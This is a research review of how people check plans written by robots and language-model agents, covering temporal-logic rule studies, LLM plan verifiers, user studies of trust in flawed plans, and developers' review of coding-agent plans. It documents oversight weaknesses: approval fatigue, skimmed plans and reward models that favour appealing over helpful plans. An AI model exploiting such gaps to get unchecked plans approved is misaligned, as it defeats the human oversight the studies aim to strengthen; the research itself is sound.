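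Luo and Liu (2024) describe a common method in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, which is to turn the rules into an automaton, a diagram whose nodes track a plan's progress against the rules. Without the deadline, the sender's rules need only three nodes: "not there yet", "reached the office" and "entered the laboratory". Each state of the plan moves a marker along an arrow, and no arrow leads out of the third node. The plan passes if the marker ends on the second node. Longer rules can produce very large diagrams. For a task with five keys and five doors, a laptop took about half an hour to build one with 65 nodes and 792 arrows.

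Testing one plan against the rules is easier than telling whether the rules exclude every bad plan. The sender's two rules don't mention the package, so a robot that arrives at 11:09 without it obeys both. Someone who approves rules instead of plans therefore has to think about everything the rules allow.

### Reading and writing a single rule

LTL has few operators, but Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began to doubt that it is easy to learn after a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake in a short introduction to LTL, and neither the speaker nor most of the audience noticed. The team then spent two years testing students from a university logic course and researchers who had used LTL before. Most of the questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

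| Share of answers that were wrong | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 later students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Translating English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing rules was much harder than reading them, and a sender with requirements has to write them. Many of the errors followed a pattern. Three of the patterns would look like this in the delivery example:

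| What the person means | What they write | What the formula requires |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never enters the laboratory | not in the laboratory | The robot doesn't start in the laboratory |
| The robot waits at the depot while the lift is reserved, however long that takes | at the depot U lift free | The same, but the lift must become free at some point |
| The robot is at the office for exactly one step | F (at the office and X G not at the office) | The robot leaves the office for good at some point, after any number of visits |

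The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always", as in the first row. When reading formulas, about half of the 57 students and most of the 11 misunderstood "until" in the way the second row shows. Even two of the researchers made the mistake in the third row.

Using English words for the operators also caused trouble. One version of the language used "after" for "at the next step", and some students wrote "red after green" as they would in a sentence. The formula was valid in the software but meant something else. English sentences were also ambiguous. "The blue light will turn on" can mean that it is on now or later, or that it is off and then comes on. In the larger student group, 18 answers fitted a reasonable reading that the researchers hadn't intended.

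The formulas were short and not tied to a real task, and the participants had no software to test their answers. But Greenman and colleagues point out that testing wouldn't necessarily expose a misunderstanding, because the software finds no conflict if the system and the rule are wrong in the same way.

### Judging what a set of rules allows

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL* (here short for "Surprisingly Tricky Logic"), tested whether people can tell if rules guarantee a good result. The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who didn't move. Participants saw a starting position and a set of rules for the blue team's plans, and chose one of three answers:

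- every plan that obeys the rules wins
- some plan that obeys the rules loses
- no plan can obey the rules

The 62 participants were volunteers from the general public and from research groups that use formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. After a tutorial with practice questions, each person judged 30 cases and earned money for every correct answer. On average, they got 45 per cent right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

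Random guessing among three answers would give 33 per cent. But the rules were sound in half of the cases, so someone who called every set of rules sound would have scored about 50 per cent, which is better than the average participant did.

People did lean towards approval. Most of their answers were right when the rules were sound, but most were wrong when the rules allowed the blue team to lose, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants looked for one winning plan that fitted the rules and stopped when they found it. But rules that allow a winning plan may also allow a losing one, and a single losing plan is enough to make them unsound. The researchers found the same lean when they reanalysed answers that Greenman's team had collected about whether a particular sequence of lights obeyed a formula.

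People were only 0.09 standard deviations more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so their confidence was almost no help in telling the two apart. Those who knew formal methods scored somewhat better overall (a correlation of 0.28), but the 13 who rated their knowledge highly were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

The researchers showed the rules as raw formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so the symbols weren't the main obstacle. Rule length made no significant difference either, though even the longest had only 49 symbols, far fewer than most real robots would need.

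The study used one unfamiliar game, and the participants hadn't practised this kind of checking. People who do it for a living might do better. Still, the result contradicts the widespread assumption that temporal-logic rules are interpretable. The researchers looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described the rules this way. Three cited research on people to support the claim, and none had tested it on anyone.

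#### Showing one's work

If people stop at the first winning plan, making them look further might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL* (here short for "Still Tricky Logic"), tried this with 55 people and a similar game, in which a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to an opponent. Participants in two of the three groups had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the rules before calling the rules sound, or one losing path that obeyed them before calling them unsound. In one of those two groups, software rejected any path that broke the rules.

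| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although drawing roughly doubled the time taken. With 13 to 15 people in each group after exclusions, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The overall average of 65 per cent isn't an improvement on the earlier 45 per cent, because this time there were only two possible answers and guessing would give 50 per cent.

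Many participants had trouble with the rules, and without feedback, 34 per cent of the paths they drew broke them. But when the rules were unsound, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with paths that followed the rules. A person could draw three valid winning paths and still miss the losing one. Unlike in the 2023 study, people were not significantly worse at judging unsound rules overall.

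One participant imagined that the robot was trying to get caught, and asked whether the rules would stop it. This is a better strategy than looking for ways the robot could succeed, and Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to use it. They also suggest having software find paths that only just obey the rules and show them to the person. They have not tested either idea in their experiments.

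#### Splitting long rules

Luo and Liu tried to make the rules easier to read by arranging them in levels. For example, a robot arm might have to place a circle first, then a diamond and a star in any order, and finally a heart. The usual notation puts this task into one long formula. In the hierarchical version, the top level gives the order of three subtasks, and the level below defines each one.

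Participants matched each formula to one of four descriptions in English. They were right 86.3 per cent of the time with the hierarchical notation and 65.0 per cent with the usual one, and they took 47 seconds per question instead of 78. But the researchers recruited 25 people and kept only 20, dropping those who did badly on these same questions, so both percentages are probably too high for people in general, and the gap between them might differ too. The paired formulas also weren't exactly equivalent, so part of the difference may come from what the formulas required rather than from the notation.

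The result suggests that people with a scientific background recognise a rule more easily when it is presented in parts. It doesn't show that they can judge what the rule allows, which was the difficulty in the grid games.

### People set the rules, software tests the plan

A computer could have answered every question in the grid games, because the researchers had defined winning exactly. They used the games as a simple substitute for wishes that are harder to define. This suggests dividing the work so that people decide on the rules and software tests the plans.

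Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025), in *VeriPlan*, built a system of this kind for everyday planning. It uses GPT-4 together with a model checker, which is a program that goes through every state a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a rule. In one of their examples, a family counsellor has to escort three relatives to another room one at a time, but two pairs of them can't be left alone together. The system works as follows:

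1. The person describes the task in ordinary language, and GPT-4 drafts a plan.
2. GPT-4 also extracts rules from the description, turns them into temporal logic and translates them back into English.
3. The person ticks the rules that are right, asks for new versions of the others, and sets a slider for how strict each rule is.
4. The model checker tests the plan and reports any broken rules to the person and to GPT-4, which tries again, up to three times in total.

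Twelve people tried the full system and three reduced versions of it. They rated the full system significantly higher than GPT-4 alone for output quality, usefulness and satisfaction, but not for ease of use. They also preferred it to a version in which they couldn't correct the extracted rules. Five gave up on that version after at most two attempts because the rules were wrong. One participant, knowing the rules were wrong, expected to have to double-check every solution.

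All these results are ratings. The researchers didn't report how many of the final plans were correct, so the study shows that people liked being able to check the rules, but not that they ended up with better plans.

The sliders also create uncertainty, because the model checker tests only a selection of the rules and is less likely to include those with lower settings. One participant, hoping to negotiate, chose 70 per cent for the rule that nobody travels without the counsellor. Four participants said they didn't understand what the percentages did.

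The model checker is exact, but GPT-4 translates both the rules and the plan into the checker's language, so the same misreading of the request could end up in both.

The English version that the person approves may not match the formula, either. In the list of templates that Lee and colleagues give, the rule for a dinner party on Wednesday at 6 pm is

G (Wednesday and 6 pm) → F dinner party

Even on a generous reading, the formula requires only that the party take place at some point from 6 pm on Wednesday onwards, so a plan with dinner on Thursday would pass. If the system translated the formula back as "There is a dinner party on Wednesday at 6 pm", almost anyone would approve it.

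### Language models as checkers

A language model can also check the plan without a formal model of the task. It can catch faults that no rule covers, such as pouring water into a closed container.

*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) combines this with temporal logic. The system translates the task into a formula, but a language model checks the plan, not a model checker. The language model reads a few steps at a time, along with the facts mentioned in the formula, and decides whether to keep, move or remove each step or add a missing one. In a plan for making tea, for example, it should detect that the tea is missing and that the robot pours twice.

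The formula adds little protection in their simplified example. "Heat water, add tea, serve" becomes

F (heat water) and F (add tea) and F (serve)

which allows the steps in any order, including serving first. The system checks the formula with separate software, but only for correct syntax. The decision about the order is left to the language model's common sense. Because it sees only a few steps on either side, it could also miss a conflict between the beginning and end of a long plan.

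*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models find faults in plans. The researchers used 100 recordings of people carrying out household tasks in a simulation. One model, the judge, marked steps that were unnecessary, contradictory or missing. A second model revised the plan, and the judge checked it again, for up to five rounds. The researchers then compared the judges' marks with faults people had identified by hand.

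| Judge | Faults found, one pass | Marks that were right, one pass | Faults found, repeated | Marks that were right, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 93% | 85–90% | 80–91% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% | 84–89% | 96–99% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 74% | 85% | 75–81% | 89–93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% | 62–68% | 98–100% |
| Fixed rules | 22% | 71% | – | – |

The ranges cover four choices of model for the revisions. No judge achieved both of the figures in the paper's summary, "up to 90% recall and 100% precision", which mean finding 90 per cent of faults and raising no false alarms. When o4-mini found 90 per cent of the faults, one in five of the faults it reported was a false alarm. DeepSeek-R1 raised no false alarms in some combinations but missed about a third of the faults. Gemini 2.5 came closest to doing well on both measures.

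These figures are for single faults, and a plan can have several. If a judge finds 80 per cent of faults and is equally likely to miss each one, it will find all the faults in a plan with three only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

The judges tended to miss misplaced steps, such as picking up an object long before using it, when the mistake was clear only from a much later step. They also sometimes marked necessary preparation as redundant. In 96.5 per cent of cases, the models stopped making changes within three rounds, but the plan could still be wrong.

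All four models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The plans also came from people, and a language model might be better or worse at finding faults in plans by other language models. For now, Hariharan and colleagues' results support using a language model to point out suspicious steps, but not assuming that a plan is correct because the model flags nothing.

### What is left for the person

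When a plan is formal, exact software can check it against the rules, so a person does not have to. The person still has to check whether the rules express what they meant and whether the model behind the plan matches the world.

The effort is more worthwhile for a rule than for a single plan, because the sender can reuse the rule for every delivery. A mistake in the rule is also repeated each time. If the sender forgets to mention the package, the software will approve every trip made without it.

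Reading the rule again may not reveal the mistake, since people in the grid games did no better with English text than with formulas. Siu and colleagues propose letting people choose between several sets of rules instead of approving one, and showing them example plans alongside the rules. In the delivery example, the software could show the sender the shortest plan that obeys both rules. In that plan, the robot would set off without picking anything up, and the sender would probably see at once what was missing. None of these studies tested whether such examples help people find bad rules.

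Examples can't reveal an error in the model, because the software generates them from that model. If the laboratory moved last month into a room on the southern route and the robot's map still shows it upstairs, the checker will pass the plan, even though the rule says exactly what the sender wanted.

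## Do people catch the errors in plans written by language-model agents?

Software can check a plan exactly only if the plan is written in a formal language, and language-model agents usually write theirs in ordinary text. For example, an agent's delivery plan that ends with "hand the package to reception" works only if someone is at reception. The plan doesn't list that precondition, so the reader has to think of it unprompted.

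A language model can write a bad plan as fluently as a good one, and that fluency can make errors harder to catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate.

### Kinds of error

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), a test of how well language-model agents plan, has error categories for misunderstanding the goal, leaving out part of the task, breaking a constraint and ordering the steps in a way that can't work. Other studies add unnecessary steps. In the delivery example, the errors could look like this:

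| Error | Example | What the reader needs in order to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread goal | The package goes to the wrong office | The original request |
| Missing step | Nobody tells the recipient that the package has arrived | An idea of what a complete plan includes |
| Broken constraint | The route crosses the laboratory, which the sender ruled out | The request and a floor plan |
| Wrong order | The robot sets off before collecting the package | Only the plan |
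| Unnecessary step | The robot calls at the canteen on the way | The purpose of each step |
| False assumption | Nobody is at reception | Knowledge of the building |

Small language models make many errors that a reader could see in the plan itself. Grigorev and colleagues examined plans that five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters wrote for 71 instructions. The plans contained 7 to 10 superfluous actions on average, and many steps were out of order. Stronger models presumably make fewer such errors, so a larger share of their errors will be ones a reader can find only by comparing the plan with something else.

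### Approving and editing everyday plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people notice flawed plans for everyday tasks. The researchers recruited 347 people online to work with an assistant that wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out in a simulation. They analyzed data from 248 participants, excluding people who failed attention checks and four who produced mostly low-quality plans. About half could edit the plan, and the others had to accept it as written. Within each half, some could approve or correct each action the assistant proposed, while for the rest the assistant ran automatically.

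The assistant turned each main step of the plan into exactly one action. Three of the six plans were correct and three had a flaw. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one.

| Task | Flaw in the plan | Calibrated trust, range across the four groups | Correct results with no user involvement |
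|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Both are in one step, so the assistant makes only the first | 0.11–0.27 | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | No step looks up the full card number | 0.11–0.21 | 78% |
| Book a television repair | The last step matches no available action, and the assistant may book the repair twice | 0.03–0.10 | 44% |
| Set weekday alarms | None | 0.80–0.97 | 95% |
| Book return flights | None | 0.82–0.90 | 98% |
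| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 0.75–0.85 | 6% |

Average calibrated trust was 0.50 or 0.51 in every group, about what someone would score by trusting all six plans. The people who couldn't edit anything all saw the same plans, so their answers are the easiest to interpret. They trusted 87 per cent of the good plans and 87 per cent of the flawed ones, so their sensitivity to the flaws was about zero.

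The scoring makes people look somewhat worse than they were. Participants judged whether the outcome would be correct, but the researchers scored their answers against the quality of the plan. In the credit card task, the assistant usually got the right result despite the missing step, so trusting the plan was reasonable, but it counted as a mistake. In the Japan trip task, the plan was fine and trusting it counted as correct, even though the assistant nearly always chose the wrong itinerary.

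The currency task doesn't have this problem, because the unedited plan always failed. Between 80 and 89 per cent of the people who couldn't edit the plan still trusted it. But the plan's flaw comes from a rule of this particular system, which turns each main step into a single action. Participants had to remember that rule from the tutorial to see the flaw, since "Buy euros, then sell dollars" would be a sensible step for a human assistant. The result is good evidence that people miss errors that depend on how an agent will carry out a plan, but weaker evidence about errors visible in the text.

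#### What editing did to the plans

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. The researchers graded the results from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 3.8 without editing to 3.6 or 3.7 with it. The currency plan improved from 2.0 to 2.3 or 2.4 because some people split the faulty step in two. All three good plans got worse, dropping from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. The television repair plan also got worse.

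Editing left most of the good plans intact. Participants started with 744 copies of top-quality plans, and 717 plans were top-quality after editing. Some of the 717 may have been flawed plans that people fully repaired, but even allowing for these, editing probably spoiled only a few dozen good ones. That was enough to lower success in the alarm task, where the assistant succeeded in 89 to 95 per cent of cases with the original plan and 75 to 82 per cent when people could edit it.

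Across all six tasks, the assistant produced the correct result this often:

| | Automatic execution | User checks each action |
|---|---|---|
| Plan used as written | 54% | 53% |
| User can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

These averages didn't differ significantly. Checking each action clearly helped in only one task, the trip to Japan, where it raised the success rate from 3–6 per cent to 22–23 per cent. The assistant had picked an itinerary that conflicted with the request, and people could compare the two. More than three-quarters of the people who could correct the trip still got a wrong result.

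The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which newer models have long surpassed. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to current assistants, which would be much less likely to drop the second currency exchange. The findings about people should carry over better, because current agents also write neat, numbered plans. One participant reported having "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

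Still, people may behave differently with an assistant that rarely fails, and none of the later studies discussed here repeats the experiment with a stronger model. The experiment also can't separate the effect of risk from that of plan quality, because the three tasks that people considered riskier were the three with flawed plans.

### Prompts that make people stop and think

If people approve plans because they look fine, an interface could make them answer a question about a plan before approving it. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, such interventions reduced overreliance on AI recommendations, but people tended to find the most effective ones frustrating or complex.

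Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of prompt on plans. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and summarising a news article. GPT-4o had written a plan and a draft for each task in advance, and everyone saw the same ones. The researchers had put errors in three of the plans: one had an inappropriate step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps. Each error carried over into the draft.

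Participants read the plan and the draft, rated how ready they were to use, answered the prompt and rated them again. Then they wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for whether it identified the seeded error. One group had no prompt. The others had one or both of these:

- **Assumptions:** choose a step and work out what the AI must have assumed, by picking from a list or writing an answer
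- **What if:** choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed

Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the "what if" group. The difference between these two was significant (p = 0.008), but neither differed significantly from the group with no prompt. The paper charts the overreliance rates without giving the numbers, but the reported effect size implies a gap of at most about 20 percentage points between the two groups.

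The experiment supports choosing the assumptions prompt over the "what if" prompt, but it doesn't show that either one helps people catch more errors than they would with no prompt.

#### An analysis that points the other way

An appendix gives accuracy rates across all five tasks, adjusted for differences between tasks and between people. As printed, they contradict the main result, because the assumptions group comes last:

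| Group | People | Adjusted accuracy as printed | Accuracy if right and wrong were swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | 33% | 67% |
| Both prompts | 59 | 42% | 58% |
| No prompt | 60 | 52% | 48% |
| What if | 50 | 58% | 42% |

The most likely explanation is that the analysis coded wrong answers as right ones. Ghosh and colleagues describe these results as consistent with their unadjusted results, in which the assumptions group was the most accurate, but the two agree only if the analysis reversed the coding. The analysis also shows people doing better on the tasks with errors, whereas the unadjusted results show them doing worse.

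If the coding is reversed, the assumptions prompt might have a clear advantage over no prompt (p = 0.002). But the appendix describes that comparison as not significant, with p = 0.33 after correction for multiple comparisons. The correction alone wouldn't raise the p-value that much, so at least one of the numbers is probably wrong. Until someone reanalyses the data, the adjusted results only weakly support either conclusion.

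The groups also differ in size. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in turn and attribute the differences to people leaving before the end. If less patient participants left the assumptions group, those who remained may have been more careful to begin with.

#### Why one prompt might work better

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that looking for assumptions suits reading a plan, because each step already contains some. Imagining a failed step is harder, since the reader has to work out how it would affect everything that follows. In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant skimmed the draft and didn't know where to start checking. When they went back to a step in response to the prompt, they noticed that the AI assumed it had information that wasn't in the source material.

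The two prompts also differed in how specific they were. GPT-4o wrote a question about the assumptions behind each step, with possible answers to choose from, while the "what if" questions came from a general template. The assumptions prompt therefore gave people extra information about the plan, which could explain its advantage just as well as the type of thinking it prompted.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and were more confident in their decisions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Perhaps people have to look for the assumptions themselves to become more accurate. However, the two studies used different tasks, and neither compared showing people the assumptions with asking about them.

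Both kinds of prompt did make people look at the plan, which many would otherwise have neglected. Designers can't assume that people have read a plan just because the interface displays it. Of the 12 people interviewed, only four started with the plan, five started with the draft, and three used the plan only for reference.

People's opinions of the prompts were a poor guide to how well the prompts worked. Ghosh and colleagues write in their summary that participants found the "what if" prompts more helpful than the assumptions prompts, but the ratings didn't differ significantly. Participants rated the combination significantly higher than either prompt alone, although it didn't significantly reduce overreliance. Among the interviewees, who had tried both kinds, six preferred the assumptions prompt and four preferred "what if".

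### Plans people prefer and plans that help

A reviewer may also have to choose between plans that have no obvious errors. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested whether people can tell which of two plans will help them more. Language models wrote two plans for each of 300 maths and trivia questions. The 126 participants compared the plans, picked the one they expected to be more helpful and then followed a randomly assigned one of the two.

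The researchers rated each plan's helpfulness by how often people reached the right answer with it and how long they took, adjusting for their skill. The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52 per cent of the maths questions and 56 per cent of the trivia questions, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

This may slightly understate people's judgement. Each plan had only about seven attempts, so the researchers will sometimes have labelled the wrong plan as more helpful, which pushes the agreement towards 50 per cent. But in a comparison that doesn't depend on those labels, people were about as fast and accurate with the plan they had chosen as with the one they had rejected, so they couldn't reliably pick what helped them personally either.

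One of the questions shows how a familiar method can mislead people. A basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, with 4 free throws and 5 two-point baskets in each game. How many three-point baskets does she average? The plan that most people preferred works with totals for the season:

345 − (4 × 15) − (5 × 2 × 15) = 135 points, which is 45 baskets, or 3 per game

The other plan starts by dividing the total by the number of games:

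345 / 15 = 23 points per game, and 23 − 4 − 10 = 9 points, or 3 baskets

Both plans are correct, but only 30 per cent of the people who followed the first got the right answer, while everyone who followed the second did. The second plan uses smaller numbers, which may have made mistakes less likely.

In other cases, the preferred plan was wrong. For one maths question, everyone chose a neatly structured plan that led to an incorrect answer. The alternative was correct but ended with a needless instruction to round the result. Some problems appeared only when people used the plan. One trivia plan used a single web search to look for the home country of a cricket team's sport, but the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The alternative split the task into two searches and worked every time. Nobody could have predicted the failure from the text without knowing how the search tool behaved.

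People tended to prefer shorter plans and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. Shorter plans did help with trivia, but none of the features the researchers measured predicted which maths plan would be more helpful.

These preferences can also affect which plans people see, because developers train language models partly on what people prefer. Balepur and colleagues tested six reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during such training. For trivia, all six agreed with people's preferences more often (60 to 66 per cent of the time) than with what helped them (51 to 53 per cent). For maths, there was no consistent difference. Training a model to write plans that people like could therefore make its plans more appealing without making them more helpful.

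Unlike in the usual review of an agent's plan, people in this study carried out the plans themselves. Most failures came from people making mistakes while following correct steps, and an agent might not make the same mistakes. When a GPT-4o agent carried out the plans, it did better with the plan people preferred in 55 per cent of the maths questions and 49 per cent of the trivia questions. So people were no better at choosing plans for an agent, although the researchers hadn't asked them to choose for one.

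### Which errors people catch

People seem to catch errors best when something visibly contradicts their request. In the study by He and colleagues, user involvement clearly helped to correct only one execution error, which was in an itinerary for Japan that participants could compare with what they had asked for. To spot the flaws in the credit card and repair plans, participants had to know which actions the assistant had available. They could open a list of these, but checking every step against it takes effort, and most participants trusted the plans anyway.

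*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports that people overlooked small errors with large effects when they reviewed a detailed list of an agent's steps with summaries in between. More detail doesn't necessarily help, because the reader still has to find the line with the error.

The writing tasks can't show whether people overlook missing steps more often than wrong ones. The tasks included both kinds of error, and accuracy differed significantly between all of them. But each error appeared in only one task, and the tasks also differed in text and difficulty, so the differences in accuracy can't be attributed to the type of error. To answer the question, a study would need to create versions of the same plan with different kinds of error and show each version to a different group.

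Some people find faults in a plan by running it. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, asked 13 experienced users of language models to repair eight plans that assigned searching, calculating and coding to different agents. Ten usually inspected and corrected the plan before running it. The other three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to change. This works for a calculation but is a poor way to check a step with real consequences, such as a bank transfer.

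#### Repairing the plan

A reviewer who finds an error still has to get it fixed. The same researchers tested this separately by breaking good plans on purpose and giving a language model exact instructions for the repair. For one set of maths problems, they also ran the repaired plans to see whether they produced the right answer:

| How the model made the repair | Right answers, average over all repairs | Right answers when a step was missing |
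|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the whole plan | 84% | 86% |
| Rewrote only the selected part, without seeing the rest | 55% | 13% |
| Produced a list of individual edits | 55% | 27% |

Rewriting only part of the plan protected the other steps, but the new part often didn't fit with them. Rewriting the whole plan worked better and left at least 97 per cent of the unrelated steps unchanged on average. Yet the people in the user study saw a full rewrite as the risky option, like "rolling a dice". Their instructions may have been less exact than the ones in this test. Either way, someone who correctly spots a missing step should read the plan again after the agent adds it.

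### Whether people know how well they have checked

The evidence suggests that people often can't tell when they have checked a plan inadequately, so they may not know to look again or ask for help. In the everyday tasks, participants' confidence in a plan was only weakly correlated with its quality (r = 0.14). The correlation with perceived risk was much stronger, and participants were less confident in plans for tasks they thought were riskier (r = −0.53). Those who could edit plans were less confident in them and reported a higher mental workload, but they were no better at telling good plans from flawed ones.

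In the same study, people who knew more about automatic assistants trusted the system more, and their trust in the results was slightly worse calibrated (r = −0.20).

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was correct, visibly broken or wrong without producing an error message. Participants often missed the errors that produced no message, while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. In an earlier study with 12 people, participants realised only when they looked back that they had accepted plausible output without checking it thoroughly.

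These participants were reviewing finished work, which they could run and test. Someone reading a plan has less evidence to judge it by, because none of its steps have been tried yet.

Careful reviewers can also become less careful as they work. The 13 people who repaired plans said they were fairly distrustful of language models and usually checked their answers. Early in the sessions, which lasted between 70 and 171 minutes, they examined intermediate results closely. As they grew tired and came to trust the system's editing tools, they accepted plausible results without verifying them. The researchers observed this in a small group and didn't measure how many more errors got through. But people who approve an agent's plans all day work much longer than these sessions, so they may check less carefully in the afternoon than in the morning.

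## How do developers review a coding agent's plan, and does the agent keep to it?

Software developers already routinely approve agents' plans. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor have a plan mode, in which the agent studies a program and proposes changes before making any. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, give the example of adding a component to an interface. The agent reads related files to see where the component belongs, searches for its dependencies, and runs commands to trace how data moves between the interface and the server. Then it writes a plan that lists which files it will modify and how. Before approving the plan, the developer can ask for revisions or, in some tools, edit it directly.

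The approved plan becomes part of the agent's instructions, so it has to include every file name and command the agent needs. The developer needs to see the few decisions that could be wrong, but in a long plan they are hard to find among these details.

### What developers say they do

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result.

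Developers rarely watched the agents work. The researchers think this is because developers split their projects into small tasks, which the agents finished quickly. Developers paid more attention to planning. One asked the agent why it thought it needed two classes and why it had laid out the folders that way. Another wrote the central piece of code by hand when the agent's plan kept missing the point.

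Some developers then checked the finished work less closely because they had the plan. They treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, which is much quicker than reading the code. One said, "I don't care what it does in between."

Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners and found that developers don't always read plans closely. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or just passed through the review step. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the changes or expected to inspect the result. One, who read at most a page before accepting, reported that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

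One of the ten developers spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line, while another barely read the code because they had already seen it in the plan. Either habit might work, but a developer who skims the plan because the code comes later, and then skims the code because the plan looked fine, hasn't checked either one carefully.

Close reading wouldn't catch every problem either. One agent proposed a dependency that couldn't work because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Another practitioner said that some constraints exist only "in someone's head". The reviewer has to supply the missing fact, as with the cancelled lift reservation in the delivery example.

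Developers also approve single actions, such as running a command or changing a file. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners about these permission requests and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48 per cent said they read the requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents reported taking more care when an action could write or delete something (77 per cent) or was unexpected (64 per cent). These figures are self-reported, so developers may well pay less attention than they say.

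### How often people approve

Atlassian's coding agent HULA writes code only after engineers approve its plan of which files to change. In deployment, engineers approved 82 per cent of the plans it successfully generated, according to Felder and colleagues. Claude Code's users seem more critical. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they reject 39 per cent of plans, but only 3 per cent of requests to approve a single action.

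The two rates for plans may not be comparable, because developers can reject a plan just to ask for a better one. The gap between plans and single actions suggests that people check plans more closely, although most of the single actions are probably routine and harmless.

Approval rates also can't show whether people refuse the right plans. Anthropic tested this with commands rather than plans. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent did after 50 or more requests. Anthropic calls this problem "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

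An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and the testers stopped only six that it would have allowed. Anthropic was arguing for turning this classifier on by default, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. But the testers did so poorly that real developers could do much better and still miss most of the dangerous commands.

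The classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It doesn't replace plan review, because a plan to build the wrong feature may contain no such actions.

### Plans designed for review

Felder and colleagues tried to make plans easier to check. Their system, Waypoint, instructs the agent to write a plan with these parts clearly marked:

- the scope, including what the plan leaves out and which sources the agent couldn't inspect
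- assumptions, each with its evidence, a test that will check it or the consequence if it is false
- important decisions, with the reasons for them and the alternatives the agent rejected
- acceptance tests for each stage, with a command to run and the expected result, or a note that a person has to judge

Details that only the agent needs are in collapsible sections. A reviewer can comment on any passage, reject an assumption or add a test, and then send the plan back for revision.

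The researchers tested Waypoint on 16 developers. Each planned two new features for an open-source bookmark manager they had never worked on, one with Waypoint and one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. One feature was a bin for restoring deleted bookmarks, and the other let users arrange the bookmarks in a list by hand. Participants decided when each plan was ready, and agents later carried out all 32 plans without further help.

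Reviewing and revising the plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it. Both figures include the time the agent spent on revisions. Participants started 21 rounds of revision in each condition, so the extra time didn't come from more rounds. They made more separate comments and requests with Waypoint, and about different things:

| What the comment or request concerned | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
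|---|---|---|
| Tests or other evidence that the work is correct | 20 | 6 |
| What the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| How to implement it | 6 | 7 |
| Clarification | 17 | 11 |
| More detail | 8 | 3 |
| How the plan is presented | 7 | 12 |
| Managing the agent or the session | 2 | 8 |
| Approval of part of the plan | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 83 | 54 |

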